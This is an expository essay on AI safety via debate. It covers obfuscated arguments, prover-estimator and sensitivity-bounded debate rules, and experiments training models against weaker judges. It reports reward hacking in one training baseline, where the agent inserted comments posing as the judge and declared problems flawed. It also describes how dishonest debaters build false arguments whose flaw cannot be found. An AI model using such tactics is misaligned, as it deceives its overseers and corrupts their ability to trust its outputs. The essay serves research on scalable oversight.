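
The remaining problem appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes reasoned that without friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine.

The argument for the wrong answer used Bernoulli's principle, which says that at a given height, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one of the pipes. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther, so water from that pipe should go farther.

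Something in this argument had to be wrong, because Bernoulli's principle assumes that the water loses no energy, in which case the pipes must squirt equally far. But every step sounded like ordinary physics, and Barnes, the honest debater, could not say which one was false.

The judge could have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. That would have given the right result here, but the judge would have had to compare two whole arguments, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. Debate was supposed to spare the judge that task by reducing the dispute to one small claim.

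In *Debate update*, a report from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which few of its many steps are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could produce such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones. One concerned a streetcar that coasts without friction from a large circular track onto a smaller one. Its speed doesn't change, because the track pushes at right angles to the motion and so adds no energy. An expert can say this in a sentence, but a judge may need to hear why each part is true. Barnes and Christiano laid out the honest argument as a tree, with each claim supported by the claims below it. The tree had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it.

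The dishonest debater can say that each claim in such a tree is probably right but that there is surely a mistake somewhere, without naming it. At the ends of the honest tree, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. Barnes and Christiano estimate that the judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

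The researchers looked for some other sign that would distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. A dishonest argument does not reflect the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest one may not either, because the debater has to replace its own shortcuts with steps the judge can follow. Many honest arguments, like the dishonest ones, are long and fail if a single step is wrong. Any step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

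### The factors of RSA-2048

A large number gives a simpler illustration. RSA-2048 has 617 digits and is the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and adds a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a large number X and makes two claims:

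- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The claims cannot both be true, but the honest debater can't say which is false, because anyone who could reliably do so could factor RSA-2048. The number has exactly one prime factor up to its square root. A debater who always knew which side of X that factor was on could keep moving X, halving the range each time, and find the factor after about 1,024 rounds.

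The honest debater can say only that one of the two claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the test's reliability contains a mistake somewhere but is too long to search.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is no sign that there are none. They expect practical cases to be less clear, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

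The example also depends on RSA-2048 staying hard to factor. Rumours spread in November 2026 that an AI lab had broken it, but they did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The article quotes Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, as saying that the rumoured result did not seem to be about RSA. OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms when they announced their cryptographic findings in December. In September, an Anthropic engineer had used the company's model Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, less than half the length of RSA-2048, which took about ten days and thousands of chips.

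### The arithmetic of long arguments

Suppose an argument has a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be true, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The chance that they are all true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 99.99% likely. Few judges can be that sure of anything in a subject they don't know.

Spot checks help very little. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have no false step or exactly one, 100 checks that find no mistake lower the probability of a false step only from 50% to 49.7%.

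Debate was supposed to do better than random checking because the honest debater would lead the judge to the mistake. An honest debater with unlimited computation can do this, but one with limited computation may have to guess. Suppose the debaters in a dispute like the one over primes can count exactly only within small intervals and have to estimate anything larger. The full range contains 1,024 small intervals, and the dishonest debater overcounts by one in each of eight, making the total too high by 8. That error is too small for the honest debater's estimates to show which half of the range it is in. After ten guesses, each halving the range, the debate reaches an interval with a mistake 8 times out of 1,024, or less than 1% of the time.

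The judge is in the same position as the overseer who could not tell good plans from traps. If the judge accepts long arguments that nobody has refuted, a dishonest debater can win with a conclusion it knows is false. The debater can predict that the judge will miss the false step without knowing where that step is. If the judge rejects all such arguments, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish.

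Barnes and Christiano describe the loss in terms of complexity classes. They argue that with efficient but limited debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems for which someone can write a proof of manageable length that an efficient judge, who may make random checks, can verify with high confidence. As far as anyone knows, MA is far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. If there is enough time to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and have a program check them, as mathematicians can with formal proofs.

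The restriction matters because people often know more than they can prove to someone else. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer, partly from having seen many similar problems, and still be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step in a reasonable time. Similarly, a trained system might rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training but have no record of the cases that supported it.

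### Would an expert notice?

The evidence that people can produce such arguments at will is fairly thin. One commenter on *Debate update* was surprised that an expert could write a false argument whose flaw an equally good expert could not find, and asked whether other experts had examined the transcripts. Barnes replied that nobody had done this systematically. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said the team had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that they would be hard to refute, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. The two reports do not measure how often such arguments misled judges.

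The same commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. An obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge to succeed. An expert may distrust it because, after solving many physics problems, they find one approach clean and another messy. That is a good reason, but it is hard to demonstrate to a judge who has not solved those problems.

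An expert's suspicion also helps more in some subjects than in others. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics, a complicated argument about forces might look fishy to someone who knows that arguments from energy are usually simpler. The perpetual motion argument about the pipes was an argument from energy. But Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looks like, and a judge overseeing a system that knows more than they do will often be in that position.

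Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's text. The honest debater could then point to any contradiction or unsupported statement. Barnes thought the suggestion was good and close to how debates would run in practice. But it works only when the whole argument is short enough to write down, so it cannot handle problems beyond the complexity class MA.

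Barnes concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. Without measurements, we don't know how often the problem would arise in training. Even if it were rare in physics, the theoretical difficulty would remain, because a limited debater can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake.

Random checks can still be enough for some long arguments. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 steps and fails only if at least 100 of them are false. If it does fail, a judge who checks 100 random steps has about a 63% chance of finding a false one, and 300 checks raise the chance to about 95%. Later debate rules therefore favour arguments that hold despite small errors.

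## Debate rules that accept only arguments able to survive some errors

An obfuscated argument works because nobody writes out all the steps behind its claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making the first debater write out every step.

Under these rules, the first debater writes a complete transcript of its reasoning, in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent points to one step it says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, and the first debater wins if the step is right. An honest opponent can find a false step by going through the transcript, because it can predict what a person would say about each step. The honest side therefore does little more work than the reasoning requires, however much computation the dishonest side uses.

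In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding which studies have them is a matter of judgement. The first debater therefore gives a probability, say 3/4, that a person would call a particular study flawed. If the opponent disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed.

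When the steps involve probabilities, a million-step transcript might contain an error of one in a million at every step. No panel of raters could detect errors that small, but together the errors might change the conclusion. The proof therefore assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If no probability is off by more than some amount, the probability of the conclusion must be off by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers needed then grows with K² but not with the length of the transcript.

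That number is fixed, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes roughly 20 million human answers even when K is 1, though constants in such proofs are often far bigger than practice requires.

The main drawback is the length of the transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post, points out that a language model may have learned efficient shortcuts from its whole training dataset. A version of its reasoning that a person could judge step by step might be about as long as that dataset.

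Writing out only the disputed step of an argument makes a debate much shorter, but it lets a dishonest debater use obfuscated arguments again, because the opponent has to know which step to dispute. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, the full transcript has a million steps, while a debate that expands only one disputed step has 2,000.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

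Prover-estimator debate keeps most of the saving without requiring anyone to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover makes the argument, and the estimator says how likely each part of it is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
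2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. These probabilities may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The rules compare the estimator's first probability with the one that its new probabilities imply. The prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses the difference if it named the wrong one. It gets nothing if it said "about right".
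5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three pieces of evidence are sound. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0.5, and the prover says this is too low. The estimator then gives each piece of evidence a 0.9 probability of being sound and treats the three as independent. These estimates imply a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 for the claim, so the prover gains 0.972 − 0.5 = 0.472 on average, multiplied by the stakes for that round.

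In the factoring example of an obfuscated argument, a dishonest prover says that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator runs the fast primality test, which shows that the number is not prime, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0. But as far as either debater can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, so the estimator gives each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9.

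These probabilities are consistent because the estimator can make each one depend on the others. If the first nine ranges turn out empty, it gives the tenth subclaim a probability of 0, so the ten can never all be true.

The prover now has to pick a range and say how the estimator is wrong about it. If it says 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Saying 0.9 is too high also averages zero. The prover could gain on average only if it knew something about where the factor was.

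The estimator's probability of 0.9 is wrong for every range, since each subclaim is either true or false. But the prover cannot predict the direction of the error, and this condition makes approval errors harmless. The honest debater only has to know as much as the prover does about where the mistake might be, whereas the older rules required it to find the mistake.

### How the estimator keeps up

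A real prover may have hunches about which subclaims are false, and the estimator must allow for all of these hunches. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

The proof builds the estimator by repeated correction, starting with one that treats every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely. Each step checks whether the prover could run a test that tells the estimator's guesses from the true answers by some margin δ, on average over many questions. If such a test exists, the step adjusts the estimator's probabilities to reduce the margin, and the process repeats.

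The adjustments must eventually stop, because each one brings the probabilities measurably closer to the truth. With *q* subclaims, the number of adjustments is at most a constant times 2^q/δ². When no tests are left, nothing the prover can compute will predict the estimator's errors by more than δ. The finished estimator consists of the starting guess and the list of adjustments. It can make each adjustment using the prover's abilities, so the computation it needs stays in proportion to the prover's.

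The bound is sensitive to the number of subclaims. Halving δ allows four times as many adjustments, but going from three subclaims to ten allows 128 times as many. The prover therefore has to split each claim into a small, fixed number of parts.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The procedure proves that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find one another way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing systems whose work people cannot judge directly should centre on learning. The gap between proving that a good estimator exists and finding one through training is a good reason to agree.

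The estimator also has to suit a particular prover. If the prover changes its tactics, the old estimator's errors may become predictable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

Finally, the estimator must be able to work out whatever the prover can. A much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator had no defence against. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the two should be similar models and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's context or its thoughts. In the plagiarism case, the estimator would have to see which book the prover had used.

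### When small errors add up

The guarantee against dishonest provers is called soundness, and it holds for any argument. Completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover can win, holds only if the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable.

Stability limits how much an error can grow between the subclaims and the main claim they support. Suppose the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability those estimates imply for the main claim must then be within ρ × ε of the truth.

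In the example with three pieces of evidence, suppose all three are sound. If the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9 and treats them as independent, its error on the claim is 0.028. But a dishonest estimator can make its errors coincide by giving a probability of 0.05 to each of the three ways in which exactly two pieces fail, and 0.85 to all three being sound. Each piece still has an overall probability of 0.9, but the claim now has a probability of 0.85. An error of 0.1 on each piece has become an error of 0.15 on the claim. This is the worst possible case, so ρ is 1.5.

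The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, which protects the honest prover. Suppose ρ is 1.5 and the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0.4, an error of 0.6. To hide the inconsistency in the next round, the estimator must be wrong by at least 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 about one of the three pieces, and the honest prover chooses that piece. Because the stakes are now 1.5 times as high, the estimator loses as much from an error of 0.4 as it would have from the original 0.6. It can postpone the loss but not reduce it, and in the last round the judge's answer decides the outcome.

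An argument that needs all its parts gives no such protection. If a claim depends on ten subclaims, all of them true, a dishonest estimator can give the claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. An honest estimator gave the same numbers to the false argument about RSA-2048. For the honest prover, the error shrinks from 1 to 0.1 in a single round, and raising the stakes by a factor of 1.5 does not make up for this.

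Designers could raise the factor to 10, which would let the honest prover pass. But the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers is roughly 1/ρ^d, where *d* is the number of rounds, so training needs about ρ^d debates to detect it. When ρ equals the number of subclaims, this is no better than picking subclaims at random.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from 2025, was wrong because that version defined stability differently. It considered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stayed close to the truth whatever had happened to the earlier ones, which left out errors that coincide. In the example with three pieces, the first two are sound, but the dishonest estimator gives the second an even chance of failing once the first fails. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who helped write the July 2026 version, found the mistake and corrected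 it by measuring errors in each subclaim's overall probability.

With the corrected definition, an honest prover can guarantee itself a small positive reward on nearly every question for which it has a stable argument. A prover that answers only 80% of questions correctly can expect at most about 80% of that reward, plus a margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation. A developer could therefore use the prover's average reward to judge roughly whether training had worked. The guarantee applies only to the average, however, so the prover might still give a particular false answer without being caught.

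### Ninety-nine papers

Three of the same researchers and Brown-Cohen have since found simpler rules with a stronger guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains them using the example of a claim that depends on published research. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of 99 papers are correct and support it.

Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers, or 66, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who doesn't know which 17 these are can pick one of the 66 at random and will expose a false answer at least 17 times in 66, or about one time in four.

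Now suppose the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim. A single bad paper would overturn the majority, and the opponent has a one in 50 chance of picking it. Under the new rules, the opponent can point out that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and the prover loses immediately.

The rules need a measure of sensitivity that works for any way of combining subclaims, not just for majorities. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. Give every subclaim *i* a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in each block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

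ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in every block.

With 66 supporting papers, every block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough.

| Prover's argument | False answers needed to overturn it | Weight on each supporting paper | Sensitivity | Chance that one check exposes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support it, majority decides | 17 | 1/17 | 3.9 | 26% |
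| 50 of 99 support it, majority decides | 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 support it, and all are needed | 1 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The opponent also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's conclusion is false, the subclaims the prover got wrong form a block, so their combined weight is at least 1 out of a total of ρ. The opponent therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

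This ρ is the same number as in the stability condition. With three sound pieces of evidence, every block contains at least two of them, so a weight of 1/2 on each of the three is enough, and the total is 1.5.

In a full debate, the prover splits the claim into subclaims, answers each one, and loses if those answers don't imply its conclusion. The opponent calculates the sensitivity and wins if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, and the prover splits that one. After *d* levels, the judge checks a single claim. At each level, a false answer leads to another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, so the judge exposes a dishonest prover with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

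With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the probability that one debate exposes a false answer is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates, with one question to the judge in each, will then expose a false answer 95% of the time. Since an honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, a single loss shows that something is wrong. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³ questions, or 970,299.

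Prover-estimator debate protects the judge only on average, and only if the estimator is matched to the prover. The new guarantee holds for each individual question and any prover strategy. The opponent also no longer needs to know everything the prover knows, only to understand how the subclaims combine, because even a prover that knows where its mistakes are cannot control a random choice. This is a major improvement for a training method, since neither side needs to keep adapting to the other.

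The small reward signal remains a weakness. A dishonest prover might still win 63 out of 64 debates, so a developer would have to average over many debates before honesty clearly earned more reward.

### A limit on any set of rules

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better on the same kind of argument. Suppose the best available argument has d levels, every split in it has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the claims at the bottom are different. For the verdict to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, the opponent and the judge must together examine at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d of the bottom claims. With ρ = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, they must examine at least 58 claims.

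If a checker asks *m* questions, there is always a set of bottom claims where reversing the true answers would make the conclusion false, and the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of examining any of them. A checker that asks few questions would therefore usually see no difference if those answers were reversed.

The count includes answers that the opponent works out by predicting the judge, so the limit applies to the total work of checking, not only to the human judge's share. An opponent that went through the whole tree could still bring the judge just one disputed claim, as in doubly-efficient debate.

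The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can ask it questions but cannot use any knowledge of how it reaches its answers. Some classical results in complexity theory are much stronger because their proofs use the code of the procedure being checked. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but they leave open whether an assumption weaker than a complete black box might help.

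Treating the judge's answers as the truth is also a problem when the judge is biased. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated gloomy claims as improbable. A prover could choose subclaims on which the judge's opinions contradict one another, and the estimator would then lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this was a big issue, especially because many organisations plan to use such methods to oversee AI systems that do safety research, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Neither stability nor random checking removes this kind of predictable error in the judge.

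### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful. They return to the older idea of an interactive proof, in which one untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. Their version is doubly efficient, meaning that an honest prover needs a manageable amount of computation and the verifier needs far less.

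Such proofs cannot exist for every task that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on all the judge's answers being right, and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore look for tasks with extra structure, and find two kinds that allow such proofs.

The first is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. The prover carries out the task and records every question it would put to the judge, with its answer. It then sends the verifier a hash of the list, a short string that prevents the prover from changing any entry later. The prover uses a cryptographic protocol to convince the verifier that the result follows from the recorded answers. To check that those answers are what the judge would say, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the judge those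 questions.

If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers, however many there are in total, and misses a false result less than 14% of the time. Repeating the procedure reduces this risk.

In the second kind of task, each of the judge's answers can matter on its own, but together they must follow a simple algebraic formula, a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so checking one random point will expose almost any false list of answers. A database can be converted into this form, but people's opinions are much less suitable because the random point will usually not correspond to any question a person could answer.

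Robustness is closely related to the sensitivity measure. Li and colleagues note that if a computation tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. Both approaches therefore accept arguments with some redundancy but handle those with none poorly.

The single prover has to carry out and record the entire computation, as in doubly-efficient debate, while a prover in a recursive debate writes out only the branches that come up. The single-prover approach also requires a precise description of the task, even if the verifier could never perform the task. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the tasks that nobody knows how to describe precisely, which include much of the work developers would most like to have overseen.

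### Correct arguments that lose

Every rule that avoids writing out the full argument rejects some correct arguments. If an honest physicist's answer requires 30 separate claims to all be true, the argument has a sensitivity of 30, and the physicist loses when the limit is 4. Most mathematical proofs would be rejected for the same reason.

These rules are safe but waste some of what the agent knows, as did the overseer who rejected good plans along with traps. They improve on a blanket refusal because an honest prover whose argument is too fragile can still win by finding a stable one for the same conclusion. For example, a programmer could support a piece of code with many overlapping tests, so that the case for it would survive if a few of the tests were wrong.

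Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. Their proof takes majority votes among the pieces of evidence, a method John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. In practice, someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. If most of the 66 papers took their data from the same faulty survey, a majority vote among them would prove very little, and a judge who read one paper at a time might never notice.

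Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and using debate for claims based on many imperfect observations. But the physics puzzles that first exposed the problem seem to fit neither category, because their arguments are written in ordinary language and depend on every step in a long chain.

In 2025 Barnes, who had run those physics debates, praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. Barnes also found the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with the assessment.

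Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked Barnes to explain. Pfau suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would not have realised that the problem only affected completeness, so the result should be significant news to them. Barnes replied that it had always been a completeness problem, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument, including honest ones. As far as Barnes could tell, the new protocol did not solve the original examples.

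Barnes seems to be right about those examples, and the later results strengthen the point. The 2026 lower bound shows that, with a black-box judge, checking a delicate argument still takes a lot of work under any rules of this kind. Pfau's point also has some merit, because it was not obvious in advance that an honest debater with ordinary computing power could resist an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, or that training could reward it for doing so.

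It is still unclear how often people and AI systems can support what they know with a stable argument. Barnes thought it plausible that the debaters in the physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, but thought counterexamples were easy to find. A system that has learned a language from huge amounts of text, without any translations, may know what a sentence means but have no compact argument for that meaning. Irving listed compactness as a requirement, along with stability and the prover's knowledge of the answers.

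Barnes hoped for a different protocol that could detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument was false if any part were. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even in a long proof that depends on every step. Rules that used this ability could accept some delicate arguments that the current rules reject.

To measure how often stable arguments are available, Pfau proposed having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge would not see the proof, so the debaters, who would, would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this setting. Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and aiming to get the right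 answer very reliably instead of just beating a baseline.

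## Training models against a weaker judge that sees the whole problem

Most early experiments on debate kept evidence from the judge, so they did not test whether debate helps an overseer work out what the evidence implies. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, describes the usual design. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, then argue for different answers to a question about it. They can show the judge certified quotations from the story. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

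Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story has to decide whether a character stole a ring. A debater who quotes the sentence in which she hides it under a floorboard gives the judge a fact he could not have worked out by thinking. The debate corrects the part of the approval error that comes from missing evidence. Debate might still be useless to a judge who has read the whole story but cannot work out what it implies.

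Debate did well when the story was hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), researchers hired members of New York University's debating team to argue over the answers. Human judges did significantly better with these debates than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and has an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also kept the story hidden, but trained language models to win the debates, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

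The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when judges could see everything. Google DeepMind summarised the evidence in 2025 as showing that, when no information was hidden from the weak judge, debate did not do significantly better than asking the judge directly. This finding comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which covered several kinds of task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues similarly concluded from the wider literature that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

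However, the 2024 study did not train anything on the judge's verdicts. Training steers an agent towards the judge's errors, so debate that adds little when the judge assesses an untrained agent's answers could matter much more after training.

### Five pairs of models on code and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge did not see the tests or answer grids used to check the answers.

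A stronger model proposed each answer and argued for it. In the debates, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge with macro-F1, which scores its verdicts on correct and incorrect answers separately and averages the two. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41.

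| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

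The small changes for gpt-oss and the weaker Qwen pair could be due to chance. The gain for the stronger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, but remained significant.

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge approved wrong answers less often (its false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points) and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program failed. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because an agent rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them.

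In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. An overseer with limited computation can therefore do even less of it when it is given a verdict.

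A single critique produced the whole gain. In the pairs that benefited, letting both sides reply to each other left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help, which suggests that the judge needed an independent check rather than just more text.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule about when debate helps. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and both could win. Elasky and colleagues trained no model, so their experiment shows that a critic can make a judge's scores more accurate, but not that the scores stay accurate once an agent is learning from them.

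### What happened to approval and correctness during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an agent of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the scoring. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

The agent solved mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The researchers measured progress using each problem's known final answer, which they did not show to the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The agent started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

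In the baseline, the judge read the problem and the agent's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The agent's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debates, the same network played both the solver and a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

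This judge had all the evidence it needed, because a mathematics problem contains everything required to answer it. The experiment is therefore a cleaner test of what happens when a judge cannot work out what its evidence implies than the reading task of Wen and colleagues, in which the reward model never saw the passage.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 630 of these and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If the judge later approves 690 correct solutions and 270 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20. Average approval has risen from 0.72 to 0.96, but the share of correct solutions is still 0.70, so the gap between them, the average approval error, has grown from 0.02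 to 0.26.

Something like this happened in the baseline. On problems the agent had not trained on, its reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient steadily fell. The agent's accuracy improved at first and then declined.

| Training signal | What the judge read | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Problem and solution | 72.6% | Reward rose, accuracy fell |
| Judge with debate | Problem, solution and critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
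| Verified answers | No judge | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak accuracy and the peak from training on verified answers, but that is only two percentage points. The stability of its accuracy after the peak matters more. A developer without verified answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that loses accuracy with further training is risky even if its peak is high.

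The baseline agent found crude ways to win votes, such as inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The agent also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the agent still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks.

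Other changes to the baseline did not help. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the agent learned to exploit it even faster. When the agent had to set out its solution in numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell rapidly.

To keep the debates stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate in those runs to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This complicates the comparison, because an agent that learns more slowly will also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak, and an experiment with a weaker judge suggests that the arguments themselves made a difference.

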